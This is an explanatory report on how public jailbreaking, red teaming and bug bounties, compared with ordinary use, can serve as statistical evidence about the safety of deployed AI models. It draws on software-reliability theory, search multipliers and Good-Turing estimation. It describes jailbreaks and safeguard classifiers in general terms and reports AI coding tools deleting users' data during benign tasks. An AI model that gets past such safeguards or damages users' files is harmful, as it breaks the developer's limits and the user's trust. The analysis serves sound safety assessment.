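# Public attacks on deployed AI models as evidence of their safety

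## What can ordinary use of an AI model show about its safety?

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, through a chat application such as ChatGPT, inside another firm's product, or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Most users want an essay, an answer or working code. Others deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and some of them publish what they find. Both groups leave a record of how the model behaved, and anyone judging its safety after release has to decide how much weight to give each record.

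Safety failures come in two broad kinds. A model may give help that its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, or it may do damage, such as deleting a user's files, while working on a legitimate task.

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). One could argue that a system used by so many people with so few disasters must be fairly safe. Safety engineers call this the proven-in-use argument, and they have spent decades working out when it holds.

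### The proven-in-use argument

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they base the case for its safety on long service with few or no failures, rather than on an analysis of its design. The phrase comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that contain electronics and software. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the usual case, in which a plant operator wants to keep a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under the standard. The operator may cite the instrument's history, but needs at least a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a log of hours in use, a record of firmware revisions, and evidence that the old application is clearly comparable to the new one.

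The operator is counting passive operating time, which is the amount of ordinary use a system has had with nobody trying to make it fail. The unit is hours for a thermometer in a chemical plant, but conversations are a more natural unit for a chat model, and tasks for an agent.

### From clean conversations to a failure rate

Suppose that each use of a system fails with the same small probability *p*, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To turn a clean record into a limit on *p*, find the value at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

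(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* conversations pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. After 100 million conversations without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 100 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces an annex to IEC 61508 that is based on the same arithmetic. For the most demanding class of continuously running system, with dangerous failures as rare as one in a billion hours, the annex's figure is 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

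The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. But even a rate of 3 in 100 million can still be a concern when a system has many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If a billion people each held one conversation a day, a rate at the upper limit would mean 30 failures a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were rude replies, but it would if they were usable instructions for a nerve agent.

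A clean record gives only limited assurance about future use, especially when a service is growing so fast that its future use will be several times its past use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion of a program who has watched it run without failure for a time *t*₀. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). By this formula, a model with 100 million clean conversations has an even chance of getting through the next 100 million without a failure, and about one chance in eleven of getting through the next billion.

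### What the bound assumes

All of this holds only if the system stays the same, people keep using it in the same way, the uses are independent of each other, and somebody notices when it fails. Each of these conditions is hard to meet with AI models.

A clean record applies to the version of the system that produced it, and Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the engineers can justify carrying the old data over. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that OpenAI released three model families between April and early September 2026, so each was the newest for two or three months. In ordinary engineering, the old record often still counts for something, because engineers can say which part changed and argue that the rest did not. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021)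 says this is likely to be infeasible for machine-learning components, since nobody can explain the models' inner workings well enough to make the argument. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, likewise assumes that thorough retraining changes the failure rate.

The second condition concerns the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A program's failure rate is an average over its inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can change even when the program hasn't. *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives a hypothetical example. A temperature sensor has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, in plants where extreme heat is rare and is always followed by a shutdown and a restart. A customer installs it, with replacement chips that the supplier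 has shown to be equivalent, in a plant where extreme heat occurs for a few hours every day. The new chips raise more error conditions in the heat, the errors accumulate in a memory area that the restarts used to clear, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, although its safety rating allows only one failure in about ten years. The inputs were within the specification in both settings and differed only in frequency.

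The way people use a chat model changes much faster than the way they run a chemical plant. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI's own figures for consumer accounts, which show that between July 2024 and September 2026 the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and the share that involved writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. A safety record from 2024 therefore reflects a different mix of uses from that of 2026.

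Evidence gathered in one setting still has some value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. From those alone, a cautious assessor could be 84.4% confident that the vehicle met its target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised that confidence to about 89.9%, where it levelled off. The ceiling depends on the assessor's starting assumptions. This was a favourable case, because the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios than the old one.

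The bound also assumes that conversations are independent. If 100 million conversations consist of a million different ones, each repeated with small variations a hundred times, then *n* is closer to a million and the bound is closer to 3 in a million. One use of software can also affect the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works correctly 65,535 times and always fails on the next run. Salako and Muhammad (2026) concede in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the assumption is "only approximate, at best" even for the separate decisions of a car's safety monitor. It is less accurate still for an AI agent that keeps a memory of earlier tasks.

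The last condition probably matters most for AI. Ordinary use does reveal failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 issue reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and confirmed by hand 547 safety failures of AI coding tools during benign work. Nearly 60% were of high or critical severity, and 170 involved lost data. But programmers tend to notice when their data vanishes, whereas a student may not notice a plausible falsehood, and a person who wanted forbidden help and got it has no reason to complain. If users and monitors together catch one failure in a hundred, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes a hundred times higher, so 100 million apparently clean conversations support a bound of only 3 in a million. Poor records add to the problem. Salako and Muhammad show that when logs count failures without recording their type, even an assessor who tries to use them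 cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log that counts needless refusals together with dangerous answers has this defect.

### Why very low failure rates stay out of reach

Even if all four conditions held, testing could not establish a very low failure rate in a practical amount of time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a classic NASA paper written with aircraft in mind, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure on one copy would take about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a satisfactory statistical test.

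Their formula divides the average time to failure by the number of copies, so a billion copies running at once would need only ten hours. The number of hours required is therefore much less of an obstacle for a popular chat model than it was for an aircraft computer. Two other obstacles remain even if the conditions hold. The hours accumulate after release, so the public bears the risk while the evidence is being collected. Also, as Daniels and Tudor point out, running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any copy will run for two hours, so a billion short chats are poor evidence about an agent left to work for a week.

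Testers can lower the failure rate by finding and repairing faults, which engineers call reliability growth, but the returns diminish quickly because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and repaired first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment with a small program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it met the aircraft standard, and that the last bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

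Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who ends up confident of an extremely low failure rate must have been nearly as confident at the start, for other reasons. Someone who requires an average of a million hours before failure and can test for only a thousand learns almost nothing from the test. Daniels and Tudor go further and reject treating software failures as random. They would prove programs correct mathematically where possible, and they point out that in nearly 30 years nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was written to the aviation standard and failed to meet its requirements. That argument also relies on service history, though of a way of writing software rather than of one program. Proof needs an exact requirement to check the software against, and "give no help with weapons" is hard to state exactly.

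The best argument for operating experience makes the modest claim that safe use so far can support somewhat wider use next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests of a new airliner might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million. No regulator could demand confidence about all of those flights in advance, but a regulator can ask for enough confidence to cover a small fleet for six months, then use that experience to support the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. An AI developer can likewise widen access in steps. However, the steps have to fit into the few months before the next model arrives, and some users, unlike airline passengers, will be trying to make the system fail.

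### Users who try to cause failures

The bound of 3 in 100 million is an average over everything people ordinarily ask. If a certain kind of request makes up one conversation in 10 million, a record of 100 million conversations contains about ten of them. Even if all ten results are clean, the failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about a quarter. This hardly affects honest users, who will almost never send such a request, but it matters a great deal if someone can send only requests of that kind.

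Adversarial probing means choosing inputs on purpose to make a system fail. People do this to AI models for many reasons. Hobbyists do it for fun and for the admiration of other hobbyists, academics for publications, and bounty hunters for the reward. Contractors do it because the model's developer pays them, and criminals because they want what the model is supposed to withhold. AI agents now do some of the work on behalf of any of these groups. This report calls all of these people and agents searchers.

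A few other terms come up constantly:

- A **jailbreak** is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.
- **Red teaming** is organised adversarial probing by a developer's staff, by contractors or by invited outsiders. It often takes place before release.
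- A **bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws of stated kinds.
- A **safeguard classifier** is a smaller AI system that watches what goes into a model and what comes out, and blocks what it judges harmful. A searcher may therefore have to defeat both the classifier and the model.
- A **patch** is a change that the developer makes after a report so that the reported failure no longer occurs. It also makes the system, strictly speaking, a new one with no record of its own.

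Searchers choose the inputs they think most likely to work and learn from each refusal. Unlike conversations drawn at random, their attempts are therefore neither representative nor independent, so the number of attempts can't simply be used as *n* in 3/*n*. The search multiplier, as used here, is the number of ordinary uses that would have the same chance of exposing a given flaw as one deliberate attempt. It might be in the thousands, or it might be zero if the searcher was looking for something else. There may also be few reported failures because searchers kept a jailbreak to themselves or never had access to the system. Does a record of few or no failures under attack support more than the same record under ordinary use, and for which failures?

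## Why can a deliberate attack reveal more than ordinary use?

Attackers send inputs that ordinary users almost never send, and they check the outputs because they hope to find a failure. An assessor therefore seems to learn more from an hour of attack than from an hour of ordinary use. How much more depends mostly on whether anyone tries the right kind of input and publishes the result.

### Many eyeballs

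The best-known version of the argument comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time volunteers wrote over the internet. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, released new versions early, sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond called the lesson Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He also put it more carefully, saying that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will quickly identify almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is harder.

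The law is about variety as well as numbers. Raymond thought that more users find more bugs because each one stresses the program in a different way. A bug that is hard for most people, he thought, will be easy for someone with the right tools. He also thought it helped that contributors select themselves, since anyone who has learned how a program works and tried to fix it probably has something useful to offer. The hobbyists who attack AI models select themselves in much the same way.

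However, Raymond's evidence was that Linux had few bugs and ran for months or years of ordinary use without going down. Such a record can miss security flaws, because a flaw that lets an intruder in may never crash the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that would each let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026).

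Researchers made a similarly surprising discovery a few weeks earlier in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that they worked partly with an OpenAI model and found two decades-old flaws through which an attacker could take over a web server without a password.

These discoveries are good evidence that attacking a program reveals more than using it. Millions of websites ran PHP for years without exposing the two flaws, which were found when people went looking for flaws with a capable tool. This is also some evidence against Linus's law, at least if everyone who uses a program counts as a pair of eyeballs.

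### How fast testing removes flaws

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* expresses the relation between searching and safety mathematically. It uses a model of reliability growth from Brady, Anderson and Ball's *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

Suppose a large program contains many bugs, and bug *i* causes a failure in a fraction *E*ᵢ of random tests. The chance that it is still undetected after *t* tests is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). While it remains, it adds *E*ᵢ to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution after *t* tests is *E*ᵢe^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Common bugs contribute almost nothing by then because testers have almost certainly found and removed them, and extremely rare bugs contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that cause a failure about once in *t* tests.

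To get the total, one needs to know how many bugs there are of each rarity. Brady and colleagues argue that a well-tested program ends up with about as many bugs that strike once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as bugs that strike once in 10,000 to 100,000, and so on up the scale. In symbols, the density of bugs with failure rate ε is *K*/ε. The total is then

failure rate = ∫ ε · (*K*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε ≈ *K*/*t*

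where *K* is a constant that reflects how good the code was to begin with. Bug records from a large number of commercial products fit this pattern well for the rarer bugs.

The formula means that reliability improves slowly. A program that has had 1,000 hours of testing and repair needs another 1,000 to halve its failure rate, or another 9,000 to cut it to a tenth. With a single bug, the failure rate would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

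Anderson used the model to address a dispute over whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Published code makes bugs easier for both to find. Testers remove more of them, attackers find the remaining ones faster, and under the model's assumptions the two effects cancel exactly, so an attacker's success rate is *K*/*t* whether the system is open or closed. Anderson had proved this in 2002. He compared the result to theorems in economics which show that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue, and which are useful because they direct attention to the conditions that real auctions fail to meet. Some people had taken his result to mean that openness never matters.

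The cancellation depends on testers and attackers getting better together. It does not occur when hostile testing is compared with ordinary use. Suppose that one hour of hostile search exposes each bug as well as *m* hours of ordinary use do, so that *m* is the search multiplier and is the same for every bug. Anderson's model then gives these failure rates:

| Testing and repair so far | Failure rate in ordinary use | Failure rate under attack |
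|---|---|---|
| *t* hours of ordinary use | *K*/*t* | *mK*/*t* |
| *t* hours of hostile search | *K*/(*mt*) | *K*/*t* |

With a multiplier of 100, a thousand hours of hostile search provide as much evidence as 100,000 hours of ordinary use, both about the risk to honest users and about the risk from attackers. The table also shows that, however the system was tested, it fails 100 times as often under attack as in ordinary use. A developer who has only a record of ordinary use and treats *K*/*t* as the risk from attackers therefore underestimates that risk by a factor of 100.

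### Hostile testers

Anderson had practical reasons to think the multiplier is large. He wrote that security testing is "much more effective if the testers are hostile", and that a vendor's paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the outsiders who attack the product once it is on sale. Those outsiders include competitors and glory-seeking research students. Motivation can also change suddenly. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, which left students in Germany with no legal way to watch it. They worked hard to break the encryption.

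Anderson also compared Windows with Linux. In the early 2000s each had about fifty reported security vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If *t* simply counted hours of use, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, and it clearly wasn't. Anderson guessed that Linux made up for having fewer users through better code (a lower *K*) and more effective testing, which he described as "in effect, a multiplier of *t*". The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

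Researchers have used simulations to measure more directly how much a deliberate search speeds up finding failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of AI agent at DeepMind, one that drove a simulated car and one that kept a simulated humanoid on its feet. With random starting conditions, a typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 trials. The researchers used data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often, to train a network to predict which starting conditions led to a fall. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell, which typically took 33 trials. In the median case, their method found a failure with 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

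Feng, Sun and colleagues report in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* that adversarial traffic made testing self-driving cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times more efficient. Their method skips the long uneventful stretches of driving and focuses on moments when a crash is possible.

There is good reason to expect large multipliers for language models too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so a query it nearly always refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to get one. An ordinary user would find one of those queries only by chance, but an attacker can search for them and concentrate on the most effective.

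The measured gains for language models are sometimes smaller. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how often given queries produce harmful outputs. Its method samples harmful outputs more often than the model would produce them, then corrects for the bias. It needed about a tenth as many samples as plain sampling. This gain leaves out the advantage a searcher gets from choosing the queries, because they were already chosen.

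### What the model takes for granted

To get his result, Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent and identically distributed, that testers discover them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He did not expect real systems to satisfy all of these assumptions, and most of his paper is about how they fail to.

Repair is often slow. By one account, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Fixing an AI model is also less certain, because retraining it to refuse one request may change its behaviour on others.

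His best example of dependent flaws is the security processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. For some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The 20 years without a published attack had been very weak evidence of security, because hardly anyone had been trying to find one. The case also suggests that the number of known flaws can jump once somebody shows where to look. Something similar can happen with AI models when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak.

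Even if all the assumptions hold, a large number of rare bugs favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each causing a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one every thousand hours, so an attacker needs only about that long to find a way in. A defender who searches for a million hours will find roughly a thousand of the bugs, but has only about one chance in a thousand of having found the one the attacker will use. The defender would still find a new bug every thousand hours or so. A long search that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence against there being a great many flaws of the kind the search can find, though it is harder to say what it shows about a single flaw.

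### A worked example

Suppose a model might have a particular serious flaw. If it does, one in a billion ordinary conversations triggers it, compared with one in ten thousand deliberate attempts. A deliberate attempt is then 100,000 times as likely to trigger the flaw, and this ratio is the flaw's search multiplier. These numbers are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get, partly because a search that finds a failure doesn't measure how probable that failure is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

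Suppose also that an assessor starts with even odds that the flaw exists. If it doesn't exist, the record will certainly be clean as far as this flaw is concerned. If it does exist, the record will be clean with some probability *s*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

probability that the flaw exists, given a clean record = *s*/(1 + *s*)

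After 100 million clean conversations in ordinary use, *s* is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the probability that the flaw exists has fallen from 50% to 47.5%. The assessor has learned almost nothing, because a flaw this rare would probably not have appeared anyway.

Searchers might instead make 100,000 attempts, all clean. That is a thousandth as many trials, but if the flaw existed, we would expect them to expose it ten times. So *s* is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, and the probability that the flaw exists falls to about 0.005%. Matching this would take 10 billion clean conversations.

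Ten billion conversations is a huge number for most products, but a service with a billion conversations a day would reach it in ten days. For the most popular AI models, volume alone could in principle make up for a multiplier of 100,000. But if people notice only one failure in a hundred, it would take a thousand days, and a leading model has usually been replaced long before then. Searchers can also test a model before the public uses it.

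The case for counting attacks as extra evidence looks very strong under two assumptions made in the calculation: that every attempt could have exposed the flaw, and that everyone would have heard about it if one had.

### When nobody tries the right kind of input

Let *u* be the chance that no searcher tries the kind of input that would set off the flaw. Let *q* be the success chance per attempt if they do try it, and *n* the number of attempts. The chance of a clean record despite the flaw is then

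*s* = *u* + (1 − *u*)e^(−*qn*)

As attempts accumulate, the second term shrinks quickly while the first stays the same. If *u* is 0.2, then after 100,000 clean attempts *s* is still just over 0.2, and the probability that the flaw exists is about 17%, rather than 0.005%. Even a billion attempts by similar searchers would leave it at about 17%.

A one-in-five chance that everybody looks in the wrong place is plausible even for a crowd of thousands, because searchers share interests and habits, copy each other's successes, and may all be unable to reach some systems or situations. Brady and colleagues describe a familiar experience in software development, in which a team debugs a program until it hardly ever fails for them, then passes it to another tester, who often quickly finds several important bugs. The first team had removed bugs only in the area it was testing, so its own failure rate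 was almost no guide to how the program would behave for anyone else.

An attempt to find a flaw can reach the right place and still miss it because the method is unsuitable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Anyone who counted those runs as attempts would have been very confident that the line was safe, but the tools seem to have had almost no chance of finding this flaw. The same model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusual security.

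Raymond's point about variety matters more here than his point about numbers. Suppose a second group of searchers, with different skills and interests, has an even chance of trying the right kind of input, whatever the first group did. That halves *u* to 0.1, and if both groups search thoroughly and find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists drops to about 9%. Doubling the first group would have achieved nothing. A crowd of searchers who all want the same thing is much less useful than you would expect from its size, and for some flaws it is no use at all. For example, people who try to get weapons instructions out of a chat model will not discover that an agent built on the same model sometimes deletes its user's files.

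### When the finder keeps quiet

The public record also depends on what people do after a success. Let *d* be the chance that the flaw becomes public if at least one searcher finds it. The chance of public silence despite the flaw is then

*s* = 1 − *d*(1 − *u*)(1 − e^(−*qn*))

With *u* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.7, a very long search with no published failure leaves *s* at 0.44. The probability that the flaw exists is then about 31%. The table gives the probability after different numbers of attempts, from the same even odds:

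| Attempts with no published failure | Someone tries the right input and any find becomes public | *u* = 0.2, any find becomes public | *u* = 0.2, *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.9% | 33.1% | 39.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 16.7% | 30.6% |

In the early rows the three columns are close together, and the number of attempts matters most. After 100,000 attempts, nearly everything depends on *u* and *d*. Hearing that the number of attempts has doubled is therefore little help in judging whether a heavily attacked model is safe. It is much more useful to hear that a new kind of searcher has joined in or that finders have started to publish more.

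The value of *d* has to be chosen carefully because the formula treats publication as one event, however many people find the flaw. That is right if all the finders have the same reason to keep quiet, such as a shared confidentiality agreement or a wish to keep using the jailbreak. But 100,000 attempts would be expected to produce ten finds. If each finder independently had a 70% chance of publishing, they would be very unlikely to all stay silent, and the probability that the flaw exists would fall back to about 17%. Secrecy therefore weakens the evidence most when finders have the same motives or when there are very few of them.

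The starting odds matter too. Under the values in the last column, an assessor who began with a 10% suspicion that the flaw existed would end at about 5%, and one who began at 90% would end at about 80%. In both cases the search divides the odds by about 2.3, and a longer search with the same *u* and *d* would not lower them further. With *u* and *d* ideal, 100,000 attempts would have divided the odds by about 22,000.

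An assessor could get the same factor of 2.3 from about 820 million ordinary conversations, provided someone would have noticed and reported any failure. So each of the 100,000 attempts was worth about 8,200 conversations as evidence, rather than the 100,000 expected from the search multiplier. If the searchers had made a million attempts with the same result, each would have been worth only about 820.

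## Can a search that finds nothing be turned into a failure rate?

The worked example used the number of attempts searchers made and the probability that each attempt would expose the flaw, but people assessing attacks rarely know these numbers. For ordinary use, the 3/*n* bound doesn't require that probability. It requires only a count of uses without a failure, provided that future inputs resemble past ones. Software testing researchers have tried for decades to get a similar figure from a deliberate search.

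### Operational testing and debug testing

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two testing methods by how reliable a program is after someone repairs every failure the tests exposed. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random, with the frequencies they will have in real use. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause a failure.

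The model uses failure regions instead of counting bugs, because programmers can repair the same failure in many ways and may disagree about what was wrong. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the program fails, where one repair would fix all the failures. Each region has a failure rate *q*, the chance that an input from real use falls inside it, and a detection rate *d*, the chance that a debug test does. A region's search multiplier is therefore *d*/*q*.

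As in Brady and colleagues' model, the expected failure rate after *T* tests and the resulting repairs is the sum of each region's failure rate times its chance of having escaped every test:

operational testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵀ

debug testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ

The model assumes that regions don't overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that each repair works and breaks nothing else. If *d* is larger than *q* for every region, debug testing does better. Most testers take that condition for granted, but Frankl and colleagues call it a very strong assumption. The results change when the multiplier is large for some regions and small for others.

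Operational testing does better in the following example. The structure is theirs, but the numbers are illustrative. A program has one failure region that users hit once in a million uses and another that they hit once in a thousand. Debug testers divide their tests equally between the two parts of the program where these regions lie. One in 20 of the tests aimed at the rare region exposes it, but tests aimed at the common one are no more likely to expose it than ordinary use is. After 50 tests, debug testers have a 73% chance of having found a failure, compared with 5% for operational testers. After 2,000 tests and the resulting repairs, however, the expected failure rate is about 0.00037 with debug testing and 0.00014 with operational testing, because the debug testers used half their tests on a failure that almost no user would have met.

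Debug testing wins, at least for a while, in a case the researchers worked out themselves. A program has 20 failure regions, one with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 19 with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Debug testers spread their tests evenly over 20 parts of the program, each containing one region. A test aimed at the large region exposes it one time in 20, but a test aimed at a small one succeeds only once in 100,000 tries. The expected failure rates after repair are:

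| Number of tests | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing does better at first because it quickly removes the one large region. It then stalls, while operational testing keeps finding the small ones. After 400 tests, the operational testers are slightly more likely to have seen a failure (69% against 64%), even though their program is less reliable. In both cases, the method more likely to find a failure leaves the less reliable program.

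Even debug testers with good intuition can do worse than operational testers. In another of the researchers' examples, a program has one large failure region and five small ones, and can meet its reliability target only if the testers find the large one or all five small ones. With six tests, debug testers who have an even chance of hitting each small region are 97% likely to find at least one failure, compared with 9% for operational testers. But their chance of meeting the target is 4.1%, compared with 5.8% for operational testers.

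Frankl and colleagues call it a "debugger's nightmare" when testers keep finding and repairing failures that hardly affect reliability. A developer who patches one published jailbreak after another may be in this position with ordinary users, who would never have typed those inputs. For deliberate misuse, however, the relevant operational profile is what people who want to misuse the model will try, and public searchers' attempts are a much better sample of that than ordinary users' inputs. Public searchers are still not a random sample of future attackers, who will know more and will face a patched model.

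### Why debug testing gives no estimate

The share of tests that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in use if the testing is operational, but in debug testing it may bear no relation to that rate. To calculate the failure rate from debug tests, you would need *d*/*q* for every failure region, including those nobody has found. If debug tests find no failures, there may be few left, or the testers' ideas about where to look may not have suited this program. Frankl and colleagues concluded that when failures in use are extremely rare, debug testing may be the only practical way to improve a program further, but that it can't show how reliable the program has become.

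Calibrating testers by their success on earlier programs gives only an average, as Pizza and Strigini explain in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (1998). Programs that look alike contain different faults, so testers who do well over many programs may do badly on the next one. In the paper's example of two hypothetical methods, the first leaves an average failure rate of 0.010 and the second 0.015, but the first leaves a program with a failure rate above 0.025 about 4% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. Someone who has to approve a single program might reasonably prefer the second. Likewise, a search multiplier measured on last year's AI models is an average that may not hold for a particular new model.

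### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A more promising approach uses what a search did find, even if none of it was a failure. It goes back to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, where they wanted to estimate the probability of an event that had not yet occurred.

Suppose a naturalist nets 200 butterflies, and four species turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 4/200, or 2%. Four of the 200 butterflies belong to a species not found among the other 199, and the next butterfly will be compared with 200 others instead of 199, so its chance of being new is almost the same. If species *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of the population, the expected chance of a new species after *n* catches is Σ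 *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected share of catches that are the only one of their species is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two differ by at most 1/*n*.

The reasoning requires every catch to be an independent draw from the same population. Even then, a million samples guarantee only that the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, according to a formula from McAllester and Ortiz that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces. By the same formula, guaranteeing a margin of one in a million would take about 26 trillion samples.

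*STADS* ("software testing and analysis as discovery of species", Böhme 2018) applied the idea to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each input corresponds to a butterfly, and its path through the code corresponds to the butterfly's species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had not crashed, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Because a crash would have counted as a new species too, this was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash the program. After 24 hours, the figure had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

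The Good-Turing estimate does turn a search that found nothing into a failure rate. The 3/*n* rule would have given a lower figure here, but it counts only crashes, whereas the Good-Turing estimate also reflects how often the search still finds unfamiliar behaviour. Böhme noted that the figure covers only inputs the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. It is the chance that the fuzzer's next input causes a failure, which may be very different from the chance that a user's next photograph does.

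### When the search learns from what it finds

AFL doesn't draw its inputs from a fixed population, because it keeps any input that reaches new code and tries variations on it. Böhme knew this would bias the estimates, but thought the bias tolerable after testing the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. One forecast for the image library was much too low, though. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the library's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, apparently because it had found a way into a new part of the library.

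Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random search "systematically and substantially" understate the risk when the search adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have to search orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. An adaptive search becomes more likely to find a given error as it goes on, but its early attempts, made before it had learned much, still count in the denominator and lower the estimated chance that the next attempt will find an error.

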